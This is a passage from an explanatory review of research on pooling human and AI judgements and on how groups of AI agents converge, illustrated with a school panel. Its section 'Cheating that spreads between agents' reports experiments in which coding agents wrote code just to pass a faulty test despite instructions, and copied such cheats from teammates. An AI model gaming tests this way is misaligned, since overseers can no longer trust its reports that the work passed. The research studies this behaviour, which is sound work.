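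This works only because the two errors differ in size. If A and B always make the same error, any weighted average of their estimates equals A's estimate. Learned weights can also correct a constant bias, by subtracting 20 from every estimate if past estimates were always 20 too high. They can't correct an error that all the models share equally and that changes unpredictably from one question to the next. In the Fermi study, a correction learned from questions with known answers removed the models' overall bias but left this shared, unpredictable error unchanged.

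Kohli's results fit this account. Standard weighting methods closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the nine models' vote and what independent models would have achieved, even when they could use the correct answers. These methods mostly give more influence to reliable models, whereas Douven's formula could also use one model's errors to offset another's. Douven's models were also more varied, ranging from small ones that run on a single computer to the large commercial ones of early 2026.

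Weighting the models' forecasts differently cannot add a fact that none of the models has. On a larger set of the same kind of questions, forecasts from a market of human traders had about half the average squared error of the plain average of the models' forecasts. This held even when Douven used the market's prices from the date the newest models' training data ended.

The school panel would also need past cases similar to its own. A year of use would give it some cases involving false alarms, perhaps enough to correct a constant bias but too few to fit reliable weights for several models.

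## Combining human and AI judgements with and without contact

People on the school panel may know things that none of the AI models know. The counsellor has read about the neighbouring district's trial, and the teachers know how often pupils joke about dying of boredom. The panel can combine this knowledge with an AI's in two ways.

A panel can use an AI as an adviser: each person reads the AI's estimate before giving their own, and the panel then averages the people's estimates. Alternatively, the people and the AI can answer without seeing each other's answers, and an aggregation rule combines them. When the AI is an adviser, its influence depends on how far each person follows it, whereas with separate answers the panel can fix the AI's weight in advance.

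### How good advice can make a crowd worse

Suppose the true number of false alarms is 60 per thousand pupils, and four people privately estimate 30, 50, 70 and 90. They are off by 20 on average, but their errors cancel, so the average of their estimates is exactly 60. An AI then tells all four that its estimate is 70, and everyone moves halfway towards it. The new estimates are 50, 60, 70 and 80, which are off by only 10 on average, but the group's average is now 65, which is 5 too high.

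Errors rarely cancel so neatly, but the same thing can happen without any luck. Suppose the panel's eight people make independent errors with a typical size of 20 (the square root of the average squared error), the AI's typical error is 10, and nobody is biased. If each person gives the AI's estimate a weight *w*, the squared errors are on average

one person: 400(1 − *w*)² + 100*w*²

average of all eight: 50(1 − *w*)² + 100*w*².

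| Weight each person gives the AI | One person's typical error | Typical error of the eight-person average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 7.1 |
| One third | 13.7 | 5.8 |
| 80 percent | 8.9 | 8.1 |

Each person is most accurate when they give the AI 80 percent of the weight. If all eight do so, each is more than twice as accurate as before, but their average is less accurate than it was without the AI. This is because averaging shrinks the people's own errors but not the AI's error, which is the same in every answer. The group's average is most accurate when each person gives the AI one third of the weight. The panel could get the same result by collecting the people's and the AI's answers separately, then giving the AI a third of the weight and the people's average the rest.

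*Enhancing the Wisdom of AI-Assisted Crowds*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, describes the same problem. Each expert has good reason to use the AI's forecast, so that forecast can get too much weight in the experts' average.

*Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2021) reports early experiments on how AI advice affects "unique human knowledge", meaning what people know and the AI does not. Someone who always copies the AI contributes none of this knowledge, however accurate they become. People who received AI advice became more accurate, but their choices became more alike and they lost some of their unique knowledge.

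Fügener and colleagues measured these changes in individuals, then used the experimental data to simulate how groups would perform. The simulated groups with AI advice did far worse than those without it.

*Right, No Matter Why (2023)* directly measured how AI advice affects a crowd's judgements, though with only five health-related statements. Before any advice, the majority judged three of them correctly. No majority changed when the AI only labelled statements true or false, but wrong advice with a plausible explanation turned all three correct majorities into wrong ones. The experiment did not measure how often real AI advice is that misleading.

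### People who would have said "I don't know"

Advice can also change whether people answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Everyone got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer.

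In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for people who could consult an AI. A replication found 44 and 3 percent. In another experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, and the figures were 35 and 1 percent. Money helped a little. When people gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and saw a reminder before every question, those with AI declined 8 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent without it.

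The researchers had chosen questions that the AI, Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always get wrong. Without payment for accuracy, people who had AI were right 9.2 percent of the time, compared with 27.5 percent for people who did not. Confidence rose from about 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale in the experiment that measured it. These figures don't show how AI affects accuracy in ordinary use. Several stronger models often answered most of the questions correctly, though all of them missed the hardest one. If the AI were usually right, people would have good reason to stop saying "I don't know". Marcoccia and colleagues did not test whether people would stop as completely with such an AI.

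The experiments covered individuals, but the result matters for any group that votes. Suppose three of the panel's eight people know enough to reject a claim and the other five would abstain. Without AI, the claim loses three to zero. If the five instead repeat a wrong answer from the AI, the claim passes five to three, and the tally does not show that all five votes for it relied on one source.

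### Physicians and models answering separately

In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) ran a large test of combining diagnoses that physicians and AI models had made separately. They used 2,133 written cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors practise on descriptions of patients. Physicians had already submitted 40,762 diagnoses, each a single disease or a ranked list. The researchers gave the same cases to five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and asked each for its five most likely diagnoses.

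To combine the lists, a program matched different names for the same disease. A disease scored one point for first place on a list, half a point for second, a third of a point for third, and so on. The program multiplied these points by a weight based on the source's accuracy on a separate set of cases. Each model had its own weight, and all physicians shared one. The disease with the highest total came first on the combined list.

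Groups of both physicians and models did better than individual physicians, individual models, and groups of only physicians or only models. Four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician, but adding one physician's list improved every model's results. Replacing one physician in a group with either of the two best models also improved the group's results.

Zöller and colleagues attribute these gains to physicians and models making different errors, and their data support this. The models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34 to 54 percent of cases, depending on the model. In those cases, a single physician listed it 30 to 38 percent of the time, most often in first place, and groups of five physicians listed it 55 to 65 percent of the time. A physician and a model that were both wrong were also less likely to name the same wrong disease than two wrong models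 were. Wrong answers in mixed groups were therefore spread over many diseases, so matching correct answers could outweigh them.

The platform's editors may have left out very easy and very hard cases, so the researchers regard the gains as an upper limit on what a clinic could expect. The models are also old, and since physicians added least to the best model, they might add less to the much stronger models of 2026. The study compared the combined lists with those of physicians working alone, so it can't show whether combining lists works better than letting physicians read the models' lists.

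### Mixed crowds need the right weights

Abels and Lenaerts (2025), in *Wisdom from Diversity*, combined the judgements of people and models on a different task, telling real news headlines from altered ones. The alterations swapped social groups, so a headline about men being better off than women might become one about women being better off than men. Individual people were right 55 percent of the time and individual models 61 percent.

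The models' mistakes overlapped much more than the people's. Pairs of models averaged 0.86 on a scale where 1 means two judges get the same headlines right and wrong, and 0 means their successes are unrelated. Pairs of people averaged 0.39, and mixed groups averaged 0.55.

The researchers formed groups of eight and combined their answers in two ways. The first was a simple average. The second used headlines with known answers to estimate how much to trust each member on each topic, such as age or gender, and was then scored on other headlines.

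| Group of eight | Simple average | Weights learned by topic |
|---|---|---|
| People | 61.1% | 74.9% |
| Models chosen at random | 65.2% | 70.1% |
| People and random models | 64.1% | 77.7% |
| Best models | 65.4% | 75.2% |
| People and best models | 67.8% | 81.3% |

With a simple average, groups that mixed people with randomly chosen models did slightly worse than models alone. The people's varied errors helped the average, but their lower accuracy hurt it about as much. Learned weights gave people influence on the topics they judged well, and both kinds of mixed group then did better than groups without people.

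People and models both believed good news about White people more readily than good news about Black people. Averaging the models preserved this bias, but in mixed groups with topic weights it was smaller and no longer statistically significant. However, topic weights, like other learned weights, require past questions with known answers.

### The hybrid confirmation tree

A simpler rule needs no past answers. In a hybrid confirmation tree, the decision takes up to three steps:

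1. A person and an AI judge the case separately.
2. If they agree, their answer is final.
3. If they disagree, a second person judges the case, and that person's answer decides.

For a yes-or-no question, the result is the same as a majority vote of two people and the AI, but the second person only has to judge the cases where the first person and the AI disagree.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared this rule with AI as an adviser in ten datasets containing more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people. Four datasets covered medical diagnosis (two on skin cancer and two on colonoscopy). In the others, people classified beer and book reviews as positive or negative, spotted fake hotel reviews and deepfake videos, judged news headlines, and predicted whether offenders would be rearrested.

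The tree was more accurate in all ten, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points and by about 4.5 overall, because of how each arrangement handles disagreement. In about 21 percent of cases, the AI was right and the person's first judgement was wrong. Advised people switched to the AI's answer in only 34 percent of those cases, whereas the second person in the tree chose it in 71 percent. In another 13 percent of cases, the person was right and the AI was wrong. Advised people did better in these cases, keeping their own answer 80 percent of the time. The second person in the tree supported the correct answer only 47 percent of the time, because cases that mislead an AI tend to mislead people too.

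Out of 100 cases, the tree therefore gains about eight right answers and loses about four. If the AI had been wrong more often, the tree could have lost more right answers than it gained.

Some datasets also included advice that came with an explanation. Across 16 versions of such advice, the tree was clearly more accurate in 11, about equal in two and worse in three. The three in which it was worse all came from the fake hotel reviews, where people working alone were right 51 percent of the time and a second person did little better than chance.

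The tree needed a second person in 22 to 49 percent of cases, depending on the dataset, while the advised person worked alone. Part of the tree's lead may therefore come from the second opinion rather than from keeping the judgements separate. Berger and colleagues also calculated the tree's results by pairing answers that people had already given alone. A second person might judge differently if they knew they were settling a disagreement between a colleague and an AI.

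### In defence of advice

If an AI tells people something true that they didn't know, their answers should become more alike. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested this with 1,500 people and 30 tasks, from forecasting share prices to dividing money with a stranger. People first said which way they were leaning, then some chatted with an AI, and finally everyone made a choice. The AI was sycophantic, in that it gave 63 percent more arguments for a person's leaning than against it.

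The choices of people with opposite leanings moved closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, although most of the 249 researchers surveyed had expected such an AI to drive people further apart. In tasks with a correct answer, accuracy rose by 0.12 standard deviations. Choices also converged more when the AI stated more facts, which suggests that people were learning from it. However, the experiment measured only individual choices, which can improve while a group's average gets worse.

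In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2025) gave forecasters AI assistants. With one unusual question excluded, a well-designed assistant raised accuracy by 43 percent and a deliberately biased one raised it by 28 percent. The researchers found no consistent sign that the assistants made the crowd less accurate by making its forecasts too similar. This is evidence against a general rule that shared advice makes crowds less accurate, although failing to find an effect is weaker evidence than measuring one.

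Another answer is personalised advice, which Fügener and colleagues report worked well both for individuals and in their simulated crowds. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments*, also found in simulations that crowds kept more of their own information when different users saw different AI verdicts. But these verdicts were independent of one another, and real models share many mistakes, so giving each panel member a different company's chatbot would probably help less than the simulations suggest.

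People can also take into account that others used the same AI. Lu and colleagues model people who judge in turn whether a news story is true, each seeing the same AI verdict and all earlier judgements. Suppose each person's private impression is right 70 percent of the time and the AI is right 85 percent of the time. The AI's verdict is then about as strong evidence as two independent private impressions that agree. The first person therefore follows the AI whatever their own impression is, and so does everyone after.

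An observer who takes a hundred identical judgements as independent will be almost certain that they are right, even though the judgements contain no evidence beyond the AI's verdict and so justify only 85 percent confidence.

The group is better at correcting the AI if people treat its verdict as weaker evidence than their own impression, because some private impressions then influence the result before everyone starts giving the same answer. The group ends up right 62 percent of the time when the AI is wrong, instead of never, and 89 percent of the time when the AI is right, instead of always. At these rates, following the AI from the start is better overall only if the AI is right more than about 84.5 percent of the time.

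Most real people seem to give the AI's verdict less weight than their own impression. Lu and colleagues fitted their model to an earlier experiment with 480 sequences of 11 people, and found that the average person gave the AI's verdict about half the weight of their own impression, but as much weight as the judgements of 3.5 earlier people. When people saw the AI's verdict before forming an impression, they gave it as much weight as the judgements of six earlier people. A minority trusted the AI more than themselves.

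Discounting works only if observers know who used the AI, and people who consult a chatbot privately may not mention it. *AI in Information Cascades* (Wang) models groups in which only some members use a shared AI. If the AI is less accurate than an independent person and more than half the members use it, the group is more likely to settle on a wrong answer than it would be without AI.

### When each arrangement should win

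For yes-or-no decisions, Berger and colleagues give formulas that show what the choice depends on. Let *p* be a person's accuracy and *a* the AI's, and assume their errors are independent. When an advised person disagrees with the AI, let *h* be how often they switch if the AI is right and *f* how often they do if it is wrong.

accuracy of the tree = *pa* + *p*(1 − *a*)*p* + (1 − *p*)*ap*

accuracy with advice = *pa* + *p*(1 − *a*)(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*ah*

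The formulas differ only in what happens after a disagreement. The tree relies on a second person who judges correctly with probability *p*, while advice relies on the first person's ability to tell good advice from bad. If *p* is 0.7, *a* is 0.8, and people switch as often as they did in the ten datasets (*h* = 0.34, *f* = 0.2), the tree is right 83 percent of the time and the advised person 75 percent. If people could check the AI's reasons well enough to raise *h* to 0.8, the advised person would be right 86 percent of the time. Advice should therefore do better than the tree when the AI's reasons are easy to check, for example when it cites a regulation that the lawyer can look up.

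Advice should also work better than the tree when the AI is far more accurate than the people. On the fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 87 percent of the time and people 51 percent. By the formula, the tree would be right on about 69 percent of the reviews, whereas people who accepted every AI verdict would have been right on 87 percent.

For numerical estimates, the number of people matters too. In the example with typical errors of 20 and 10, giving the AI 80 percent of the weight improves the average of five people or fewer, makes no difference with six, and harms the average of seven or more. A teacher who has to decide alone at night whether a message is serious has no other people's judgements to average with, so she should usually look at the AI's verdict.

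A group can also use both arrangements if its members write down their estimates before they see the AI's. *Enhancing the Wisdom of AI-Assisted Crowds* proposes a correction that moves the average of the advised estimates back towards the average of the first ones if people used the AI too much, and further away if they used it too little. Suppose the panel's eight people first average 70, the AI estimates 40, and everyone gives the AI 80 percent of the weight, so their new average is 46. With the typical errors from the example, the best estimate is 60, so the correction would move the average more than halfway back to 70. In three laboratory experiments, the corrected average was at least as accurate as the AI alone, the crowd without advice and the crowd with it, and often more accurate.

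The panel would need a reasonable guess at how accurate its people and the AI are to work out the size of the correction. But it can't make the correction if it has only the estimates people gave after seeing the AI's answer, so it should collect their first estimates, including every "I don't know", before anyone sees that answer.

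## How AI agents pull groups toward one view

If the school panel's four AI agents run on similar models, they will tend to make the same mistakes even before they communicate. Once they can read one another's posts and answer again, they may also adopt a view simply because most of the others hold it. An agent that would have recommended alerts if it had answered alone might then recommend against them.

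### A formula for following the majority

In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly AI agents follow a majority. They ran groups of 50 agents that all used the same model. Each agent supported one of two opinions, such as "national surveillance" or "digital privacy". At each step, they picked an agent at random, showed it which opinion each of the other 49 supported, and asked it to choose which opinion to support.

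The group's lean, *m*, is the share of agents that support the first opinion minus the share that support the second. It runs from −1 to 1, and a split of 35 to 15 gives 0.4. For almost every model and pair of opinions, the probability that an agent chose the first opinion closely fitted

½ × (1 + tanh[*b*(*m* + *h*)]),

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1 and passes through zero. Physicists use the same formula for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the others while an outside field pulls it one way.

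The number *b* measures conformity. If *b* is zero, agents ignore the others and choose at random, and the larger *b* is, the more reliably they follow even a slight majority. The number *h* is the model's own bias, which is positive if the model favours the first opinion. The formula adds *h* to *m*, so the two are on the same scale. A 55 to 45 majority for the second opinion cancels a bias of 0.1 towards the first, and a 70 to 30 majority cancels a bias of 0.4.

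### When a majority can outlast the agents' own bias

Suppose *b* is 2 and the model favours the first opinion, but 95 percent of the agents currently support the second. If *h* is 0.1, an agent that sees this group chooses the first opinion 4 percent of the time. That is less than the 5 percent who already support it, so the majority lasts. If *h* is 0.4, the agent chooses the first opinion 12 percent of the time, so support for it grows, and each new supporter makes the next one more likely. If all the agents answered at once in repeated rounds, the average share supporting the first opinion would rise from 5 percent to 12, 19, 29, 49, 82 and then 98.

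To find the exact limit, note that the new answers have an average lean of tanh[*b*(*m* + *h*)]. The group therefore stops moving when

*m* = tanh[*b*(*m* + *h*)].

On a graph, the left side of the equation is a straight line and the right side is an S-shaped curve. When *b* is large enough and *h* is small, they cross three times. Most agents go against their bias at the lowest crossing and follow it at the highest, and the middle crossing is the tipping point between these outcomes. Raising *h* lifts the curve until the two lower crossings merge. Above that value of *h*, no majority against the bias can last.

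At the limit, the curve just touches the line, so both have the same slope. The line's slope is 1 and the curve's is *b*(1 − *m*²), which gives *m* = −√(1 − 1/*b*). Substituting this into the equation above gives the largest bias that a majority can override:

√(1 − 1/*b*) − (1/*b*) × artanh √(1 − 1/*b*),

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. For *b* = 2, this is 0.707 − 0.881/2, or about 0.27. A majority can therefore override a bias of 0.1 but not one of 0.4. If *b* is 1 or less, the curve is too shallow to cross the line three times, so no majority against the bias lasts.

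The opposing majority also has to start above a tipping point, which is about 60 percent when *b* = 2 and *h* = 0.1. A smaller majority usually disappears, and a larger one usually grows.

### Nine models and 100 pairs of opinions

De Marzo and colleagues estimated *b* and *h* for nine models on 100 pairs of opinions. Most of the pairs were political, but a few were on harmless topics, such as pizza versus pasta. The bias was small enough to override on more than 60 percent of the pairs for Gemma 3 27B, a Google model that anyone can download, about 60 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 30 percent for GPT-5 Mini.

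They then drew 20 pairs at random for each model and ran ten groups on each pair, starting each group with 95 percent of its agents against the model's bias. The formula correctly separated the pairs where this majority lasted from those where it collapsed.

Groups of Gemma agents that started evenly split always came to support "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification". When 90 percent of the agents started in favor of biological sex classification, almost every group stayed with that view. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, groups ended up favoring renewable energy regardless of the starting split.

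Temporarily adding agents that all hold one view can have the same effect as a lopsided start. When the researchers added 35 agents that always supported "biological sex classification" to a group of 50, the group moved to that side and stayed there after the researchers removed the 35. An official who wanted to sway the school panel's agents might therefore need to add extra ones only briefly. But on renewable energy, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect.

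The curves were similar across five wordings of the prompt and groups of 20 to 500 agents. In larger groups, conformity stayed about the same or rose slightly, and the models' own bias tended to shrink, so larger groups may get stuck on one view more easily.

The test is less demanding than it sounds, because the agents in the test groups answered the same kind of prompt the researchers had used to estimate *b* and *h*. Its success shows that individual responses add up to the predicted group behaviour, but not that agents would respond the same way in a real discussion.

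These agents exchange no arguments and have no memory, even of their own last answer. Each one reads 49 opinions and answers from scratch, so it never gives up a position in the ordinary sense. An agent that remembered its reasons might keep its position longer.

De Marzo and colleagues also turned off or minimised step-by-step reasoning in the models that have it, but more reasoning would not necessarily help. In Mansuri and colleagues' hidden profile experiments, agents changed their private answers to match the majority's more often when reasoning was switched on, and groups gained less from discussion.

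The word "misaligned" in the paper's title can also mislead. De Marzo and colleagues use it for any group that holds the opposite view to the one it would reach from an even split, whether or not that view conflicts with human values. On many of these pairs, people disagree about which side is better. If a model's own bias is mistaken, a majority that overrides it improves the group's answer.

### When agents see only some of the others

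Every agent in these groups sees all the others, so the results may not carry over to sparser networks. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) asked agents whether they would share a political post after some of their contacts had shared it. When 2 of 10 contacts had shared the post, an agent shared it at most 1 percent of the time. When 20 of 100 contacts had shared it, which is the same proportion, an agent did so between 20 and 94 percent of the time, depending on the post.

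Although the proportion is the same in both cases, the agents with more contacts respond far more strongly. Predictions that ignored the number of contacts were therefore wrong about how far posts would spread, especially in networks where some agents had many more contacts than others. When Baumann and Starnini compared random networks of 1,000 agents with an average of two or five contacts each, three of the four posts needed fewer initial sharers to spread widely in the denser network.

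This is one of the few direct tests of network density with AI agents, but it used only one small model, Mistral 7B, and prompted the agents to maximise engagement. Agents may also have shared posts without believing them.

Density may matter for another reason. In Mansuri and colleagues' mathematical model, a wrong majority can trap a group only if each agent sees several others at once. An agent that sees one other at a time has no majority to follow, and a single correct statement can change its answer.

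### Agents that converge on the right answer

Letting agents give reasons can make their agreement more accurate. In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) tested 9,600 groups, typically of 32 agents, on maths problems with two possible answers and on political statements. In each of eight rounds, every agent sent its contacts its current answer and one reason for it.

On the maths problems, groups became more accurate on average. Majorities that started wrong switched to the right answer more often than majorities that started right switched to the wrong one. In the formula El and colleagues fitted to the results, agents with the right answer had more influence than agents with the wrong one. De Marzo and colleagues' formula gives every supporter of either opinion the same weight, which makes sense when agents see only a list of opinions.

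Discussion of the political statements, which had no correct answer, often moved groups to the political right. El and colleagues attribute this kind of drift to leanings in the underlying models. These models were small or fairly old, such as GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B. Other researchers have found that discussion also shifts the moral judgements of AI groups.

Agents may also converge on the truth because their model learned it in training. In *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents* (2023), agents that all started with false opinions moved towards the scientific consensus. In terms of De Marzo and colleagues' formula, the model's bias towards the truth was too strong for a false majority to override. On the school panel, that bias would help with well-known facts about privacy law but not with the false-alarm rate of a chatbot that nobody has used yet.

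Stronger evidence that discussion helps comes from a task whose answers no model could have memorised. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, models estimated the number of plastic disks in each of 14 photographed jars, which held between 38 and 589. The average of 12 estimates that groups agreed on after discussion had a much smaller error than the average of 36 estimates that models made alone. For all 14 jars, the models' individual estimates after discussion were at least as accurate as the agreed ones, so the groups didn't need to agree on one number to benefit from discussion.

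Even when discussion improves accuracy, it makes agreement less informative. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), three agents that had debated for twelve rounds were equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for agents that spent the same number of rounds reconsidering alone. If the panel's agents agree after a long exchange, the people should count that agreement as roughly one opinion.

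### Group bias without individual bias

De Marzo and colleagues' groups start from a bias that each agent already has. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) found in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* that groups can also develop a bias that none of their agents shows when tested alone.

In each round of a naming game, two agents from a group of 24 each chose a letter without seeing the other's choice. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent had a record of its last five rounds but no indication that it belonged to a larger group. Although the agents earned nothing for agreeing as a group, all 24 ended up using the same letter.

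Agents running on Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 Meta model, could choose only Q or M. In their first round they chose M 50.8 percent of the time, which is consistent with chance. In the second round they almost always kept a letter that had matched and changed one that hadn't. This favored neither letter, and M's share was 48.7 percent.

The bias appeared in the third round, among agents that had failed to match twice. Agents that had just played Q and seen their partner play M switched to M 85 percent of the time, while those that had just played M and seen Q switched to Q only 45 percent of the time. M's overall share rose to about 56 percent. From then on, agents met and matched on M more often, which pushed the group towards M.

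Testing each agent with an empty memory would not reveal this bias, because it depends on what the agent has just experienced. If the school district tested its four agents one at a time, it could miss a bias that appears only after the agents disagree with one another.

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) followed up in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* by measuring how models respond to every possible memory and using the results to simulate much larger groups. Sometimes the group reversed its agents' individual preference. Single Llama agents favoured "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". The group's choice also depended on the model. Individual agents from four models had nearly identical leanings between "her" and "his", but groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her", and groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents settled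 on "his".

Larger groups were more predictable. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the share of runs that ended with "African" rose from 63 to 100 percent as the groups grew. In small groups, chance early in a run often decides the outcome, so if the panel's four agents agree on a term, they might well have agreed on a different one in another run.

Barrie and Törnberg object that the models may recognise the naming game from their training data and know that such games end in agreement. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli answer that recognising the game would not tell an agent which letter will win. The models they asked about the game also assumed they faced a single opponent. The reply is convincing about the bias, whose direction differs between models, but less so about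 the agreement itself, since agents can reach it with little more than a habit of keeping what worked.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also copy behaviour that their instructions forbid. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems that each included a faulty test, which every correct solution failed. Vaid instructed them not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not finish the task. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code just to pass the faulty test.

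Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 94 percent of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat labeled "accepted", compared with 4 percent of those that had seen only honest work. To check that seeing the cheat caused the difference, Vaid planted cheats in some records. One planted cheat labeled "accepted" raised the cheating rate from 44 to 96 percent for Luna and from 17 to 58 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra.

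The first of those starting figures is high because one sentence in the instructions said that code would count as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Agents seem to have read this as permission to cheat, and even among those working alone, 30 of 68 did.

Agents also copied cheats that had been rejected, so permission does not fully explain the copying. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34 percent of the agents that then saw them cheated too. A visible cheat shows agents how to pass the faulty test, which no honest solution can pass. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting rejected cheats from the record stops the spread.

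Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. Each network had one planted agent that always cheated. On one problem, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. In the networks where honest agents posted no warnings, the share of cheaters rose from 11 to 30 percent in three rounds. Cheating spread even though the networks were sparse, with only about 2 percent of the possible links.

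On a second problem, however, all 3,055 submissions followed the rule, even though those networks also contained a cheater. How far cheating spreads evidently depends a lot on the task. Vaid tested only programming problems with a faulty test, which are unusual because honest work can't succeed.

Warnings helped if they came early. When an honest agent named the faulty test in the team's chat, 20 percent of agents cheated if the cheat had no label in the record, but 82 percent did if it was already labelled "accepted". Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. In an earlier study that Vaid cites, an older Claude model copied cheats more often than GPT-5.5, so this resistance may not extend to Anthropic's other models or to other tasks.

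### How the share of AI members changes agreement

Hemmatian and colleagues point out that most research on networks covers groups of only people or only AI systems. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) mixed people and AI systems in varying proportions.

Each group had 24 members, who described the same abstract shape in one English sentence in each of 40 rounds. Each time, a program paired them at random, showed them each other's sentences and paid the people more if the two sentences were similar in meaning. The people knew that a partner might be an AI but not how many AI agents there were. The researchers measured agreement as the average similarity of all the sentences in the last round, with 1 meaning that they were identical.

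| AI agents in the group | Agreement in the last round | Compared with people only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.695 | |
| 3 (12.5%) | 0.751 | +8.0% |
| 8 (33.3%) | 0.534 | −23.1% |
| 12 (50%) | 0.594 | −14.5% |
| 18 (75%) | 0.725 | +4.3% |

People seemed to agree more when their group included a few agents, less when agents made up a third or a half of it, and more again when agents were a large majority. The groups with 3 and 18 agents agreed about equally well but on very different descriptions. Those with 3 agents came to describe the shape as something like a sitting rabbit. In those with 18, the common words were "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical", and hardly anyone compared the shape to a real thing.

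Chen and colleagues attribute the agents' influence to a shared starting vocabulary. The agents all ran on the same model, so their first descriptions were much more alike than the people's. They also changed their wording less from round to round. A person who met several agents in a row would therefore read similar phrases each time, while the people's phrases still varied widely. In groups where at least a third of the members were AI agents, people moved further towards the agents' original wording than the agents moved towards the people's.

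People resisted the agents' wording at first. After the game, they guessed who had written some of their partners' sentences and rated how willing they would be to adopt each one. They were about half a point less willing on a five-point scale if they thought the writer was an AI, after allowing for how similar the sentence was to their own and to the group's. They were more willing to adopt sentences closer to the group's usual wording, which favoured the agents as their wording became the norm.

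In the group with 18 agents, people became more willing to adopt a sentence if they thought an AI had written it, though that group had only six people. People were less satisfied with the final description when most members were AI agents, so they had evidently gone along with wording they did not much like.

The eight agents had less influence when they ran on a weaker model. Switching from the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 to the 7-billion-parameter version raised agreement from 0.534 to 0.725. Chen and colleagues explain that the weaker agents could not keep their wording consistent, so people were free to converge on one another's. This fits the result of a related test, in which telling the stronger agents to stick to their own wording lowered agreement by a further 9.6 percent.

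The study used only one group for each condition, and its significance tests treat members' scores as independent even though the members had influenced one another for 40 rounds. The fall in agreement is the best-supported result, because it appeared with 12 agents and in all three groups that had eight of the stronger agents, whether or not the agents were told how to behave. The gain with 3 agents and the recovery with 18 each rest on a single group, so either could be due to chance.

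The people were also students at Chinese universities writing in English, so agents that could readily supply English phrases may have influenced them more than they would influence native speakers.

In a naming task, no description is wrong and the only aim is to match, so copying a partner makes sense. The same behaviour could do harm on the school panel, where a member who copies others may not share a useful fact. The experiment shows whose words a group is likely to adopt, but it can't show whether people would give up a correct estimate or drop a moral objection because several agents disagreed with them.

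Wording can still affect a judgement. The panel has to define "serious distress", and four of its twelve members are agents, the same proportion as in Chen and colleagues' least united groups. If the agents all describe distress as a list of warning phrases, the counsellor and the teachers may start to discuss it that way too, although they would normally think about how a particular pupil has changed. As with estimates, it would help if the people wrote their own definitions first.

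## AI systems that carry information between people

An AI system can also help a group without answering the question itself. On the school panel, it might ask the counsellor, who hasn't posted all day, what they know about false alarms, or pass a parent's argument from one conversation to another. Only the people vote, so the AI's own mistakes about pupils aren't counted, but it can still influence which facts come up, who hears them and how soon everyone agrees.

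### A facilitator that doesn't know the answer

*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* tested AI facilitators, which guide a discussion without voting, on a hidden profile task with 414 people in 138 groups of three. Each group had to choose the best of three candidates for a professorship. The candidates were rated average, good or exceptional on ten attributes, such as teaching and citations. All three members saw the ratings for four attributes, and each member also saw the ratings for two attributes that the others couldn't see. Candidate A counted as the best because A had four exceptional ratings and the others had three each, but each member saw ratings that favoured a different candidate.

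A program checked the chat every ten seconds. When somebody had posted, GPT-5 scored three possible steps from 0 to 100:

- summarise the discussion
- nudge a quiet member to contribute
- play devil's advocate by making a case for another candidate.

A long silence from one member raised the score for a nudge, for example, and quick agreement raised the score for devil's advocate. If the highest score was above 70, GPT-5 received a separate prompt to write the message in under 75 words. If anyone posted in the meantime, the program threw the message away and started again. The model's only information about the candidates' ratings came from what members had posted, so it could not work out the right answer before they did.

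In a third of the groups, a facilitator sent each member private messages. In another third, the facilitator's messages were public, and the rest had no facilitator. A group succeeded only if all three members voted for A. With either kind of facilitator, 56.5 percent succeeded, compared with 32.6 percent without one.

| | No facilitator | Private messages | Public messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 46 | 46 | 46 |
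| Private facts about A mentioned, out of six | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Unanimous for any candidate | 23 | 37 | 38 |
| Unanimous for A | 15 | 26 | 26 |

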